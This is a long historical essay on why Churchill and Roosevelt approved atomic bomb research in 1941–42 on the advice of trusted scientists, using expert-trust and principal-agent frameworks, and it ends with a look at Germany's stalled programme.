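# When governments defer to researchers on transformative technology they do not understand

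## What does it mean to defer to researchers on a technology one does not understand?

Governments have several times let research on a powerful technology go ahead on the word of the people who wanted to do it, without understanding what the technology would change. When the British prime minister Winston Churchill backed work on an atomic bomb in a minute to his military chiefs on 30 August 1941, he wrote that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (Attlee and Churchill, 1945), published on the day of the Hiroshima bombing, reproduces the minute. It is puzzling that a capable leader could approve something so large while apparently thinking of it as a better explosive.

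Governments later gave similar approvals, some of them wise, in weapons physics, fusion research and biology. A technology is transformative when it changes the conditions of politics, war or economic life, and not only one activity within them. Many people now expect this of frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. These models write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after building it.

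### Deference and its neighbours

To defer is to accept another person's judgement without being able to check it. Delegation means handing over a task while keeping the power to set its limits and check the result. A minister who orders a bridge is delegating, because she sets the route and the budget, an inspector tests the span by loading it with lorries, and anyone can see whether it stands. She can also set the budget of a physics programme and audit every invoice, yet defer completely on whether the physics is sound. A single approval therefore often involves delegation on one point and deference on another.

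Neglect differs from deference because a neglectful official has neither formed a judgement nor accepted anyone else's. The two can look alike from outside, since the research continues in both cases. A programme that survives because no one senior ever asked about it, for example, has been neglected.

Ordinary trust in experts is harder to separate from deference. Most patients cannot check a diagnosis, but few trust their doctors blindly. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts without understanding the subject: how well each argues against the other, how many other experts agree, what qualified assessors think of them (as shown by credentials, for example), what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Goldman also distinguished "esoteric" statements, which only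 an expert can judge, from "exoteric" ones, which an outsider can check, sometimes only later. For example, only an expert can judge whether a bomb design will work before it is tested, but anyone can see the result of the test.

When a technology is new and secret, most of this evidence is unavailable. Nobody has a track record of building it, rivals cannot argue in public, and the few people competent to assess the work are often working on it. Their agreement may add little, as in Goldman's example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, where a hundred disciples are no better evidence than the guru alone. A leader can still see the researchers' interest, since it is usually known that they want the project.

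Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use these tests even in ordinary conditions. A smooth debater can beat an expert. Agreement among experts counts only if they reached it independently enough, and judging how much independence is enough takes knowledge of the field. On Levy's view, the tests let people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so they work well only for people whose existing sources are trustworthy. If Levy is right, ordinary trust and deference differ in degree, and a head of government depends heavily on having chosen the first adviser well.

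### Four things an approver can understand

Someone who approves a line of research may or may not understand its feasibility (whether it will work), its cost (what resources it will take), its effect (what the resulting technology does physically) and its consequence (what that technology changes politically). Effect and consequence together make up its significance.

Suppose a town council approves a bypass. The councillors know that engineers can build it, what it will cost, and that it will take traffic off the high street. But they do not ask how it will affect the shops, and they do not foresee that shoppers will leave with the traffic and half the shops will close.

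The philosopher Scott Buchanan drew a similar distinction in Hutchins, Buchanan and colleagues (1963), in *Science, Scientists, and Politics*, though he sorted the judgements by who makes them. A scientist judges whether a finding is true, a technician judges whether a device works, business applies its own standards, and society at large decides, loosely and by social pressure, whether the result is desirable. Buchanan thought a further judgement had gone missing, one by scientists with enough general education to tell the community "yes" or "no" about the uses of their work. This division helps explain how a government can get excellent answers about whether a technology is feasible but none about its consequences, since it may have asked only people whose job was to judge feasibility.

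Experts knew about the atomic bomb's effect early. Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* recounts that on 10 May 1941 the Cambridge physicist G. I. Taylor sent his colleague James Chadwick a letter about the blast, in time for a meeting of the government's scientific committee nine days later. That was more than three months before Churchill's minute. But a blast calculation cannot show how rival states will behave once several of them have the weapon. Physicists may have good views on that, but their physics does not make them experts on it. A leader who rightly defers to them on the physics can easily defer to them on the politics too, without noticing that it is a separate judgement.

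### Snow's "cardinal choices"

The best-known general statement of the problem comes from C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a scientist and who recruited scientists for the British government during the Second World War. In his 1960 Godkin Lectures at Harvard, published as *Science and Government*, Snow called it a bizarre feature of advanced industrial societies that "a handful of men" make the "cardinal choices" in secret and cannot know at first hand "what those choices depend upon or what their results may be" (quoted in Jardine 2012, *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*). What the choices depend upon is largely whether the technology is feasible, so these men lack first-hand knowledge of both its feasibility and the consequences of their choices.

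Snow used "cardinal choices" to mean those that decide whether people live or die. His examples were the decisions to start work on the fission bomb, to use it, and to build the fusion bomb, and the American and Soviet decisions about long-range missiles. He thought much the same happened in public health, where nobody intends harm. Snow (1960), in *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, also said the pattern held in Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, whatever their constitutions said. Quotations often drop his qualifier, kept by the blog Chicago Boyz (2014), that people without first-hand knowledge make these choices "at least in legal form". The minister who signs may be approving what an adviser has already settled, a situation Snow illustrated with the quarrel between two wartime scientists, Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann.

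Snow wanted scientists "active in all the levels of government", as Time magazine reported, and no lone scientific "overlord" among politicians. His critics mostly accepted his account of the problem but disputed his remedy. In *Salesmen in Power* (1961), a review of the lectures for The Spectator, Geoffrey Barraclough pointed out that many non-scientists had doubted Britain's strategic bombing policy, and that scientists spread through the government would have made no difference to the Suez adventure of 1956. Toulmin (1962), in *Scientist-Overlord*, mainly blamed Churchill's assessment of the advice he received. He argued that no committee structure can stop a prime minister from listening to a friend, and that a prime minister sometimes ought to do so.

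The British state may have been less short of scientific knowledge than Snow implied. *Myths of decline* (Edgerton, 1996) reports that in the early 1970s, 26 per cent of the most senior British civil servants had a scientific, mathematical or technical education, compared with 14 per cent in Germany and 10 per cent in Italy. Edgerton was attacking Snow's earlier lecture on the "two cultures", and his figures are from a decade later and describe officials, not ministers. Still, Snow himself had noted that John Anderson, the minister Churchill put in charge of the bomb work, had once done research in inorganic chemistry.

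A writer in The New Atlantis objects more broadly that leaders also decide on wars with little knowledge of history and on budgets with little knowledge of economics, and asks why science should be singled out. I think the best answer for Snow's defenders is secrecy. Economists argue in the newspapers, so a badly informed finance minister will hear from them, whereas a minister who approves a secret weapon hears only from the people cleared to know about it. Snow's account of who decides, and in what conditions, therefore holds up better than his remedy. More scientific training would help a minister judge what is feasible, but it is much less clear that it would help them judge what the consequences would be.

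### The principal-agent problem

In standard economic terms, a government is a principal that wants something done, and its researchers are agents who do it and know more about it. In their classic 1976 treatment, Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed that this arrangement has costs whenever the two sides differ in interests or information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises their account as identifying three costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and a "residual loss" from decisions that still differ from those the principal would have made.

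A government might monitor research through a review panel and seek assurance through a promise of a demonstration by a fixed date. But the researchers know more than the government does, want the work to continue, and write the reports the government uses to judge it. A panel that relies on those reports will miss whatever the researchers leave out.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes adverse selection, in which the principal has poor information about an agent's abilities before handing over a task, from moral hazard, in which the agent can later act on information that the principal cannot see. For a research programme, adverse selection means funding the wrong team or idea. Moral hazard means that the team can drift towards what interests it, or keep reporting that the work is promising after it has begun to have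 doubts.

Even a hardworking agent can distort the result. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which deals with automated decision systems, describes designers who put too much effort into removing the errors that others are likely to notice or blame on them, and too little into removing the rest. A laboratory could similarly perfect the demonstration that ministers will attend and neglect a question that no minister will think to ask. Officials are themselves agents of the public, and secrecy weakens the public's check on them just as officials' ignorance weakens their check on researchers.

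This model explains biased reports very well but Churchill's minute less well, because it assumes that the principal knows what he wants to find out. A completely honest agent who answers the question he is asked can still leave the principal ignorant of everything outside it. Sometimes it is the agent who sees the danger and tries to warn the principal.

### Three ways to fail

It helps, then, to keep apart three failures that people tend to run together.

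A leader may approve a project that works without grasping its significance. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) finds that even in 1944 Churchill had only a "dim understanding of the bomb's revolutionary potential". A leader may also fail to heed people who do understand the significance and try to explain it. The same article describes how Churchill rebuffed British officials who pressed that year for talks with Washington on the bomb's use and its postwar control. Churchill apparently failed in both ways, but the difference matters because in the second case the government already had the knowledge it needed.

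A leader who defers to researchers may buy something that does not work. Snow worried about governments "at the mercy of scientific salesmen", but these salesmen often believe in what they are selling. Snow called this enthusiasm the "euphoria of gadgets", a phrase that Memex's *The culture crosser* repeats.

The remedies differ and to some extent conflict. Rival experts and rigorous tests protect a government from a bad purchase, but they do little for a leader who never asks what a successful project would change. A government that demands proof before it will listen is also likely to reject some true warnings along with the false promises. Deference is sometimes the right choice, when the researchers are right and waiting would be harmful.

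### The physics of the two bombs

Readers need a little physics to follow the nuclear cases. In fission, a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. These can split other nuclei in turn, which is called a chain reaction. If every fission causes two more, about eighty doublings are enough to split all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium, in less than a millionth of a second. This releases as much energy as many thousands of tonnes of ordinary explosive. If the lump of uranium is too small, too many neutrons escape through its surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount that keeps the reaction going.

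Only some materials can sustain a fast chain reaction. One is uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs or slows the neutrons without splitting. The two are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than one per cent, so separating them in the 1940s took enormous factories. The alternative is plutonium-239, which forms inside a reactor, where the chain reaction is slow and controlled. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons there and turns into plutonium-239 within days. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it.

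A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, uses ordinary explosives to drive uranium-235 or plutonium suddenly past the critical point. A fusion bomb, also called a hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb, gets much of its energy from joining the nuclei of heavy forms of hydrogen. These nuclei join only at many millions of degrees, so a fission bomb has to set off the fusion fuel. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so designers can keep adding more. Fission bombs of the 1940s had the force of tens of thousands of tonnes of TNT, while fusion bombs can reach tens of millions.

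## How did Britain and the United States come to approve the atomic bomb?

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, and by the following spring physicists in several countries could see that it might lead to a bomb. Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt seriously backed the idea until the second half of 1941. In the meantime it spread through telephone calls, letters and small committees, and each leader ended up approving what one trusted adviser presented to him.

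### The first American committee

In March 1939 George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia University, telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for its representatives to meet Enrico Fermi, who had recently left Italy. The Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed, but nothing else came of the meeting. Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, published in August 1945, that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly knew what to do. A small group of foreign-born colleagues, centred on the Hungarian Leo Szilard, did most of the early lobbying.

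Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner went to see Albert Einstein in July 1939. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August, raising the possibility of a uranium bomb. The Churchill Archives Centre notes that he expected it to be so massive that a ship would have to deliver it. Alexander Sachs, a New York economist with access to the president, took the letter to Roosevelt in October and argued that the government should encourage the research.

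Roosevelt responded by appointing a committee of three: Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. It met on 21 October, with Szilard, Wigner and Sachs attending, and reported to Roosevelt on 1 November. The members said that atomic power and an atomic bomb were both possible. They recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide to measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The Army and Navy provided the first $6,000 in February 1940, and the researchers had spent only about $3,200 of it by November.

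When the committee met again in April 1940, its members had learned that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been set aside for uranium research. They still made no definite recommendation, because a measurement at Columbia was unfinished. Smyth suggests using money as a rough measure of activity. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000, while one radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million.

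Roosevelt accepted that the subject deserved a look, gave it to a committee, and seems to have thought little more about it for two years. That is closer to neglect than to deference, though the committee's caution made some sense given the physics its members had. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the Americans were thinking about slow neutrons, which uranium-235 absorbs most readily. A slow-neutron bomb would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split. A bomb needs the fast neutrons that come straight out of each fission, and by Ord's account the American programme did not consider this for two years, until the British pointed it out.

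In the first review by the National Academy of Sciences, *Report of the Uranium Committee* (May 1941), the physicist Arthur Compton still wrote, mistakenly, that a bomb would need a material that splits on capturing slow neutrons. He discussed bombs after ship propulsion and estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would take three to five years, on an optimistic view. If Roosevelt had asked for the best scientific opinion in the country that spring, he would have heard that a bomb was possible but a long way off.

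### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum and the MAUD report

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, could not join the secret radar work going on a few feet away because Britain classed them as enemy aliens, but nobody had thought to bar them from nuclear physics. Graham Farmelo, who wrote a history of Churchill and the bomb, said in an Oxford lecture that Frisch asked what would happen if someone could isolate pure uranium-235, a question others had missed.

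A French estimate published in May 1939 had put the critical mass at 44 tons. Frisch and Peierls assumed fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, and arrived at a pound or two. This was much too low. The Hiroshima bomb held about 51 kilograms of uranium-235, and by Ord's account its design needed a little under half of that to go critical. But the error hardly mattered, because the correct amount was still light enough for an aircraft to carry.

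Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They argued that if Germany had such a weapon, no shelter would work on a large scale, and the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. They therefore urged Britain to start production quickly, even if it never meant to use the bomb. The British programme's founding document thus included a recognisable argument for nuclear deterrence as well as the physics.

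Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist who headed Frisch and Peierls's department, took their memorandum to Henry Tizard, Lindemann's rival in Snow's story, who oversaw research on air warfare. Tizard had put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to one the year before, but he passed the memorandum on. A committee under the physicist George Thomson first met on 10 April 1940, about a month after Frisch and Peierls had the idea. It excluded them at first, and according to Farmelo it sent them a note asking them to keep their own idea secret. The committee's code name, MAUD, came from a puzzling line in a telegram, which turned out to refer to the housekeeper of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

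In its July report, the MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but had become convinced as the work went on. They thought a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a separation plant would cost about £5 million and that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. To help readers picture the blast, they described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within about three-quarters of a mile.

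It was a good report for a lay reader, and it stated its main weakness openly. Nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because any amount below the critical mass will not explode. In Goldman's terms, the central claim would stay esoteric until someone had paid for a whole plant. To limit the risk, the committee proposed spending in steps, with no very large sums until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant.

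The report contains much less about politics. The committee thought the bomb was likely to be decisive in the current war. It added that the effort would not be wasted if peace came first, since no nation would risk being without such a weapon. This implies that several countries would have atomic bombs, but the committee had not been asked to explore that implication and took it no further.

### Churchill's approval

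Frederick Lindemann, who had become Lord Cherwell in 1941, was the intermediary between the MAUD report and the prime minister, Winston Churchill. The historian Kevin Ruane (2022) describes how Churchill would ask Cherwell, whom he called "the Prof", to summarise a technical subject in ten lines. Cherwell wrote more than 2,000 such minutes during the war, including one on the MAUD report on 27 August 1941.

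In the minute as historians usually quote it, Cherwell told Churchill that the people working on the bomb put the odds at ten to one in favour of success within two years. His own estimate was between even money and two to one against. He was still quite clear that Britain must go ahead, because of what would follow if Germany built the bomb first. He also wrote that the country with the bomb would be able to "dictate terms to the world", and he wanted that country to be Britain.

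This was better advice than Cherwell's reputation might suggest. A prime minister who knows no physics cannot easily tell how far to discount the hopes of enthusiasts. Cherwell did it for him, lowering their odds from ten to one in favour of success to even or worse, and then explained why the project was still worth backing.

Three days later Churchill sent the Chiefs of Staff the minute in which he said he was content with existing explosives. In the same minute, which Attlee and Churchill reproduce, he proposed action "in the sense proposed by Lord Cherwell", named John Anderson as the minister responsible, and asked what the Chiefs thought. They recommended immediate action with the maximum priority. The government set up a directorate under the cover name Tube Alloys, headed by Wallace Akers of Imperial Chemical Industries, the company that had supplied the MAUD Committee's estimate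 that material for a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

Churchill deferred almost completely to Cherwell alone on whether a bomb was feasible. A panel of government scientists under Lord Hankey was reviewing the MAUD report at the time, but its findings did not reach Anderson until late September, several weeks after Churchill had made up his mind. The National Archives' *Tube Alloys Project* file holds the covering letter sent with the findings, beside Cherwell's minute. Inside the MAUD Committee, the physicist Patrick Blackett circulated memoranda arguing that Britain could not build the bomb on its own in wartime, and Farmelo judges that he was right. Blackett and Cherwell detested each other, so Cherwell was unlikely to present the argument to Churchill sympathetically.

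The Chiefs' endorsement adds little as a second opinion, because they had no independent way to judge the physics. They also did not stay informed for long. When Anderson pleaded in 1944 for more people to be told about the project, Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin, according to *Britain and Hiroshima*.

Churchill's minute does not mention cost, but the omission is less alarming because he was approving a larger research programme, with a plant of about £5 million to come later. The MAUD Committee's figure for the plant was far too low, and Britain discovered this at fairly little expense. Churchill recalled in his 1945 statement that by the summer of 1942 preliminary experiments had shown that the plants would have to be vast. Britain could not build them without wrecking its munitions programme, and they would have been within range of German bombers, so the plants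 were built in America.

I don't think Churchill's 1941 minute by itself can show that he was ignorant of what an atomic bomb would do. Read alone, its line about existing explosives suggests that he understood very little. But he had been writing about nuclear energy for years, with Lindemann supplying the science. In a 1924 article he imagined a bomb the size of an orange with the force of a thousand tons of cordite. In August 1939, after a briefing on fission, he wrote that the human race was "crawling nearer to the point when it will be able to destroy itself completely". Farmelo says that Churchill was enormously proud of the minute and often quoted it, which suggests that he meant the line as understatement.

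Churchill's conduct afterwards is stronger evidence that he had not taken in the consequences. On 11 October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to propose that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Britain was ahead then, which gave it bargaining power, but Churchill took seven weeks to send a tepid reply. Ruane attributes this to Cherwell, who wanted a British bomb, and adds that most other government scientists thought Cherwell far too hopeful about what Britain could do alone. Churchill did not consult them. A year later Cherwell had changed his mind, but the Americans no longer wanted an equal partnership. Churchill's 1945 statement omits all this and implies that the two efforts joined as soon as Roosevelt's letter arrived.

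Farmelo finds very little activity by Churchill on the atomic bomb in the archives before April 1943. *Churchill and the Bomb*, his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, calls it remarkable that a man who had known about the idea of nuclear weapons for so long took so long to grasp the need to work with the Americans. In a review of Farmelo's book, the historian Paul Addison writes that the bomb never caught Churchill's imagination the way a giant trench-cutting machine had early in the war. Churchill had pursued that machine with great excitement and demanded scarce resources for it.

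Cherwell told Churchill about the consequences in a phrase about dictating terms, and Churchill approved the project, apparently without working out what the phrase meant for British policy. It is also unclear whether Cherwell was the right man to rely on. Physics Today's *Churchill's Bomb* says Farmelo portrays Cherwell, born Frederick Lindemann, as a physicist whose best work was long behind him by the early 1930s. His advice to begin the project was sound, but his advice that Britain proceed alone was poor, and Churchill followed both just as readily.

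### How the British findings reached Washington

In the usual account, Briggs was to blame when Britain sent the MAUD report to Washington and heard nothing back. Oliphant flew over to find out why, and discovered that Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists on his committee. Oliphant then went directly to Ernest Lawrence, the leading experimental physicist at Berkeley, and the two of them argued for a bomb until the government listened. Ord gives roughly this account and counts Oliphant among the individuals who changed the course of the project.

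The official histories complicate this account. By 1941 Briggs reported to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research, and Bush's deputy was the chemist James Conant. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Bush and Conant received a draft of the MAUD report through their London office only days after a disappointing second review from the National Academy of Sciences, dated 11 July. They therefore had the British findings about a month before Churchill did. Smyth mentions Oliphant's visit as one of many informal discussions and does not mention that Briggs filed the British reports away. But Smyth had reasons to be discreet, since he had sat on the enlarged uranium committee under Briggs and was writing an official account.

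The two versions are broadly compatible. The report reached the administrators, who were not yet convinced, but not the physicists who would have fought for it. By his own account, Conant had been arguing that the uranium work should be put aside until after the war. Hearing Lawrence and Compton set out plans for a definite weapon changed his mind in September 1941. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014), he replied that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first", and that it would take everything the country had.

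That same month, a Soviet agent passed a summary of the MAUD report to Moscow. The report explained clearly how to make a bomb, but it had gained attention in Washington only after a visitor argued for it.

### Roosevelt's approvals

Bush had asked Compton's academy committee for a third report, this time with specific questions about critical mass and destructive power. The Department of Energy says he did this partly to verify the British results. But he went to the president without waiting for the report.

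Vannevar Bush met Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. He summarised the British findings, discussed what a bomb would cost and how long it would take, and stressed the uncertainties. Roosevelt wanted the work to go fast but authorised only research and development. Bush was to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what price. He could explore construction needs with the Army, but he needed further authorisation to go on to production. Roosevelt said he could find the money. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* has the fullest short account of the meeting.

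They also limited policy discussions to Roosevelt, Wallace, the secretary of war Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. This circle became known as the Top Policy Group. The working scientists were to keep out of policy.

Compton's committee reported on 6 November that a fission bomb of "superlatively destructive power" was as certain as any untried prediction could be (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and attributed the range mainly to one poorly measured property of uranium-235. It expected the separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million and the rest of the work perhaps $30 million. It thought bombs might be available in significant numbers in three or four years if the country made every possible effort.

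The American review was only partly independent of the British one. Smyth says the two were independent because Compton's committee never saw the British review. If they had been, their agreement would count strongly in the bomb's favour under Goldman's test for agreement among experts. But one of the committee's appendices uses a secret British paper on how efficiently a bomb would explode, and Lawrence, who signed the committee's report, had already heard the British results from Oliphant.

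The Americans clearly did reach their own conclusion on one important point, though, which was how much damage a uranium bomb would do. They had heard that G. I. Taylor in England expected it to do as much damage as TNT releasing the same energy. They expected a tenth as much, because they thought much of the energy would be lost as heat. Taylor's letter to Chadwick had put the blast at 30 to 50 per cent of the TNT equivalent, so the Americans had misunderstood his view, and his real figure was closer to the truth than theirs. Their mistake shows that the committee was not simply repeating British conclusions.

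The academy's discussion of the bomb's effects shows that these scientists pictured it as a more concentrated explosive for the kind of bombing campaign being fought in 1941. They took an estimate that devastating Germany's military and industrial targets would require 500,000 tons of TNT, and calculated that 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235 would do the same. They warned in their conclusion that within a few years such bombs "may determine military superiority", but did not discuss what would happen if two hostile countries had them.

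Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Ten days later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and Roosevelt did not answer until 19 January 1942. His handwritten note began "V. B. OK" and continued, "I think you had best keep this in your own safe". By then Bush had already appointed Lawrence, Compton and the chemist Harold Urey to run the main lines of research, and an engineer from Standard Oil to plan pilot plants. Wallace had called a meeting on 16 December that approved the new arrangements. Bush had acted within the limits Roosevelt set in October, so the note confirmed work already under way and changed very little.

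In his next report, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, dated 9 March, Bush (1942) said the subject was more important than he had believed in October. The material seemed more powerful, a bomb would need less of it, and production looked more certain. He expected to choose the best methods and start production plants by the next summer, and thought the War Department should then take over. He attached a list of 26 contracts worth about $2.6 million, nearly nine times what the government had approved for uranium by the previous November. The contracts included a pilot plant building and 36 tons of uranium metal.

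Two days later, Roosevelt (1942) replied in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* that the whole thing should be pushed with due regard to time, which was "very much of the essence". He did not object to the War Department taking over, provided Bush was certain it could guarantee absolute secrecy. He sent this report back too.

### How good were the estimates?

Both leaders acted on numerical estimates, and Ord has compared the British estimates with what happened. The table adds the American estimates of November 1941 and converts pounds to dollars at the wartime rate of four dollars to the pound.

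| | British estimate, July 1941 | American estimate, November 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in a bomb | 10 to 11 kg | 2 to 100 kg | about 51 kg |
| Cost of separation plant | $20 million | $50 million to $100 million | at least $870 million |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | none given | about $97 million |
| Energy released, in TNT | 3,600 tons | about 300 tons per kg | about 13,000 tons |
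| First bomb | end of 1943 | late 1944 to late 1945 | summer of 1945 |

The British plant estimate was more than 40 times too low. One might suspect that the Americans simply built a much bigger plant, but the two were similar in scale. The MAUD Committee had in mind a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, or about 365 a year. At the end of the war the American plants were producing enough for one Hiroshima bomb every two months, which comes to roughly 300 kilograms a year. (The committee's own summary translates its plant's output into three bombs a month, where Ord has ten a year, but this makes no difference to the plant cost.)

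The committee's estimate of the operating cost per bomb was about 70 times too low. Ord points out that this was partly because the real bomb used five or six times as much uranium as the committee had assumed. Per kilogram of uranium, the estimate was still roughly 13 times too low.

The committee's physics was far more accurate. It predicted an explosion of 3.6 kilotons, equivalent to 3,600 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb produced about 13 kilotons. (The 1,800 tons in its summary is a figure for damage, and presumably allows for energy that does not go into the blast.) The real bomb also contained about five times as much uranium-235, so the predicted energy per kilogram, 360 tons of TNT, was quite close to the actual figure of roughly 250. Ord considers the yield estimate good enough for practical planning, which seems right.

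The scientists predicted the bomb's yield much better than its cost because the yield followed from measured properties of the nucleus and a calculation that several physicists could check. The cost depended on industrial machinery that no one had built and that had to be scaled up enormously from laboratory work. The MAUD Committee based its estimate only on types of fine metal gauze that already existed, and expected improvements to make the plant cheaper. Compton's group was more cautious and did better, though its plant estimate was still about nine to seventeen times too low. A leader who found these scientists reliable on the physics could easily have trusted them equally on cost, where they knew much less.

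The low cost estimates may have misled Britain into starting, since a realistic forecast of $870 million would probably have ended the discussion. For the United States, the error hardly mattered in the end. Ord calculates that the entire American programme cost about $1.8 billion, as much as the country spent on the war in nine days. He also suggests that ignorance may have helped with the plutonium bomb, because the Americans might have abandoned a route that worked if they had known early how hard the bomb would be to detonate.

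### Was Roosevelt delegating or deferring?

Roosevelt's approval looks much more careful than Churchill's. Roosevelt limited what Bush could do, asked for the two things he most needed to know, whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, and kept the decision on production for himself. This is close to a textbook case of delegation, and it suited the evidence, because estimates of the critical mass ranged from 2 to 100 kilograms and only further research could narrow them. A few million dollars was a reasonable price for that research. Churchill's minute contains no such limit, although the MAUD Committee's plan to spend in steps had a similar effect in practice.

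But delegation also requires a way to check the result, and Roosevelt's was weaker than it looks. He learned about the project mainly through Bush, who ran the research, chose its leaders, made the final decisions on recommendations for construction contracts and sat on the policy group that was supposed to consider the whole question. Bush even kept the reports, since Roosevelt sent them back to him. Compton's committee was a partial safeguard, but Bush had commissioned it, framed its questions and delivered its answers. There is no sign that he abused this position. He was frank in his letters about difficulty and uncertainty, and he volunteered that the academy's findings were more conservative than the British ones. Roosevelt was still relying on Bush's honesty and judgement, much as Churchill relied on Cherwell's.

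The check before production also weakened somewhat as the war went on. In October 1941 Roosevelt wanted to know whether to go further. In March 1942 Bush told him that production plants could start by the next summer, and Roosevelt's reply dealt only with speed and secrecy. He approved construction that June, based on another report from Bush. He could still have said no, but he had already told Bush that time was of the essence, and probably only a technical failure would have led him to refuse.

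The main reason for hurrying was the German programme, but no one had checked its progress. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since fission had been discovered in Berlin. Bush wrote to Roosevelt in March that the United States might be in a race, but that he had no indication of how far the enemy had got and had "taken no definite steps toward finding out". This was an exoteric question in Goldman's sense, one that spies and intelligence officers could investigate without mastering the physics. Roosevelt could therefore have tested his adviser's assumption, but he did not mention the question in his reply and apparently did not try.

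Roosevelt knew enough about the bomb's effect to make his decision. Bush and the academy had told him that it would be enormously powerful, and their disagreements with the British about blast were too small to alter the decision. Unlike Churchill in his minute, Roosevelt also recognized that the bomb raised questions of policy, and he created a group to deal with them. In his March letter, Bush wrote that considerations of "general policy and of international relations" had been limited to this group for the present. He mentioned only one meeting of the group, which had dealt with funds, and he reported no conclusions about how the bomb would affect relations between states. Roosevelt had not asked for any. The research stage he set up in October could establish whether the bomb would work and what it would cost, and those were the only questions he had given Bush to answer.

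## Why did Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan decide differently?

The basic physics behind the bomb was public by the spring of 1939. In April a team in Paris reported in *Nature* that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. The German, Soviet and Japanese governments all funded some fission research during the war, but Germany and Japan never made a full-scale attempt at a bomb, and the Soviet Union did so only after Hiroshima. Comparing these countries with Britain and the United States helps separate the effect of the advice leaders received from that of the resources they had.

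### Germany

The German army took up fission research early. Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how the Hamburg scientist Paul Harteck told the military authorities in the spring of 1939 that the new physics would probably make possible an explosive many orders of magnitude stronger than any other, and that the first country to use it would have "an unsurpassable advantage". When war broke out in September, before Roosevelt had seen Einstein's letter, the Army Ordnance Office took over the research and released physicists from military service to do it.

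The leading theorist on the project was Werner Heisenberg, who had won the Nobel Prize for helping to create quantum mechanics. According to Plokhy, he calculated in December 1939 that a bomb would need hundreds of tons of nearly pure uranium-235. A few months later, Frisch and Peierls estimated a pound or two. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that the German bomb programme never started. It argues that several physicists in Germany could have produced an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, but none did, and nobody in authority asked them to. One of Heisenberg's reports on reactors ran to 42 pages and gave half a page to a nuclear explosive.

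David Cassidy, Heisenberg's biographer, is kinder. He writes in Physics Today that a talk Heisenberg gave to officials in February 1942 was accurate about bomb physics in all essentials, "as far as it goes". Both judgements could be right if Heisenberg could describe a bomb in outline but had never properly worked out how much uranium it required, which anyone deciding whether to build one needed to know.

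By then the army was losing interest. The war in Russia had begun to go badly and the army wanted weapons it could use soon, so it handed the project to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, heard about the work that April from General Friedrich Fromm, who told him over lunch that some scientists were on the track of a weapon that could annihilate whole cities.

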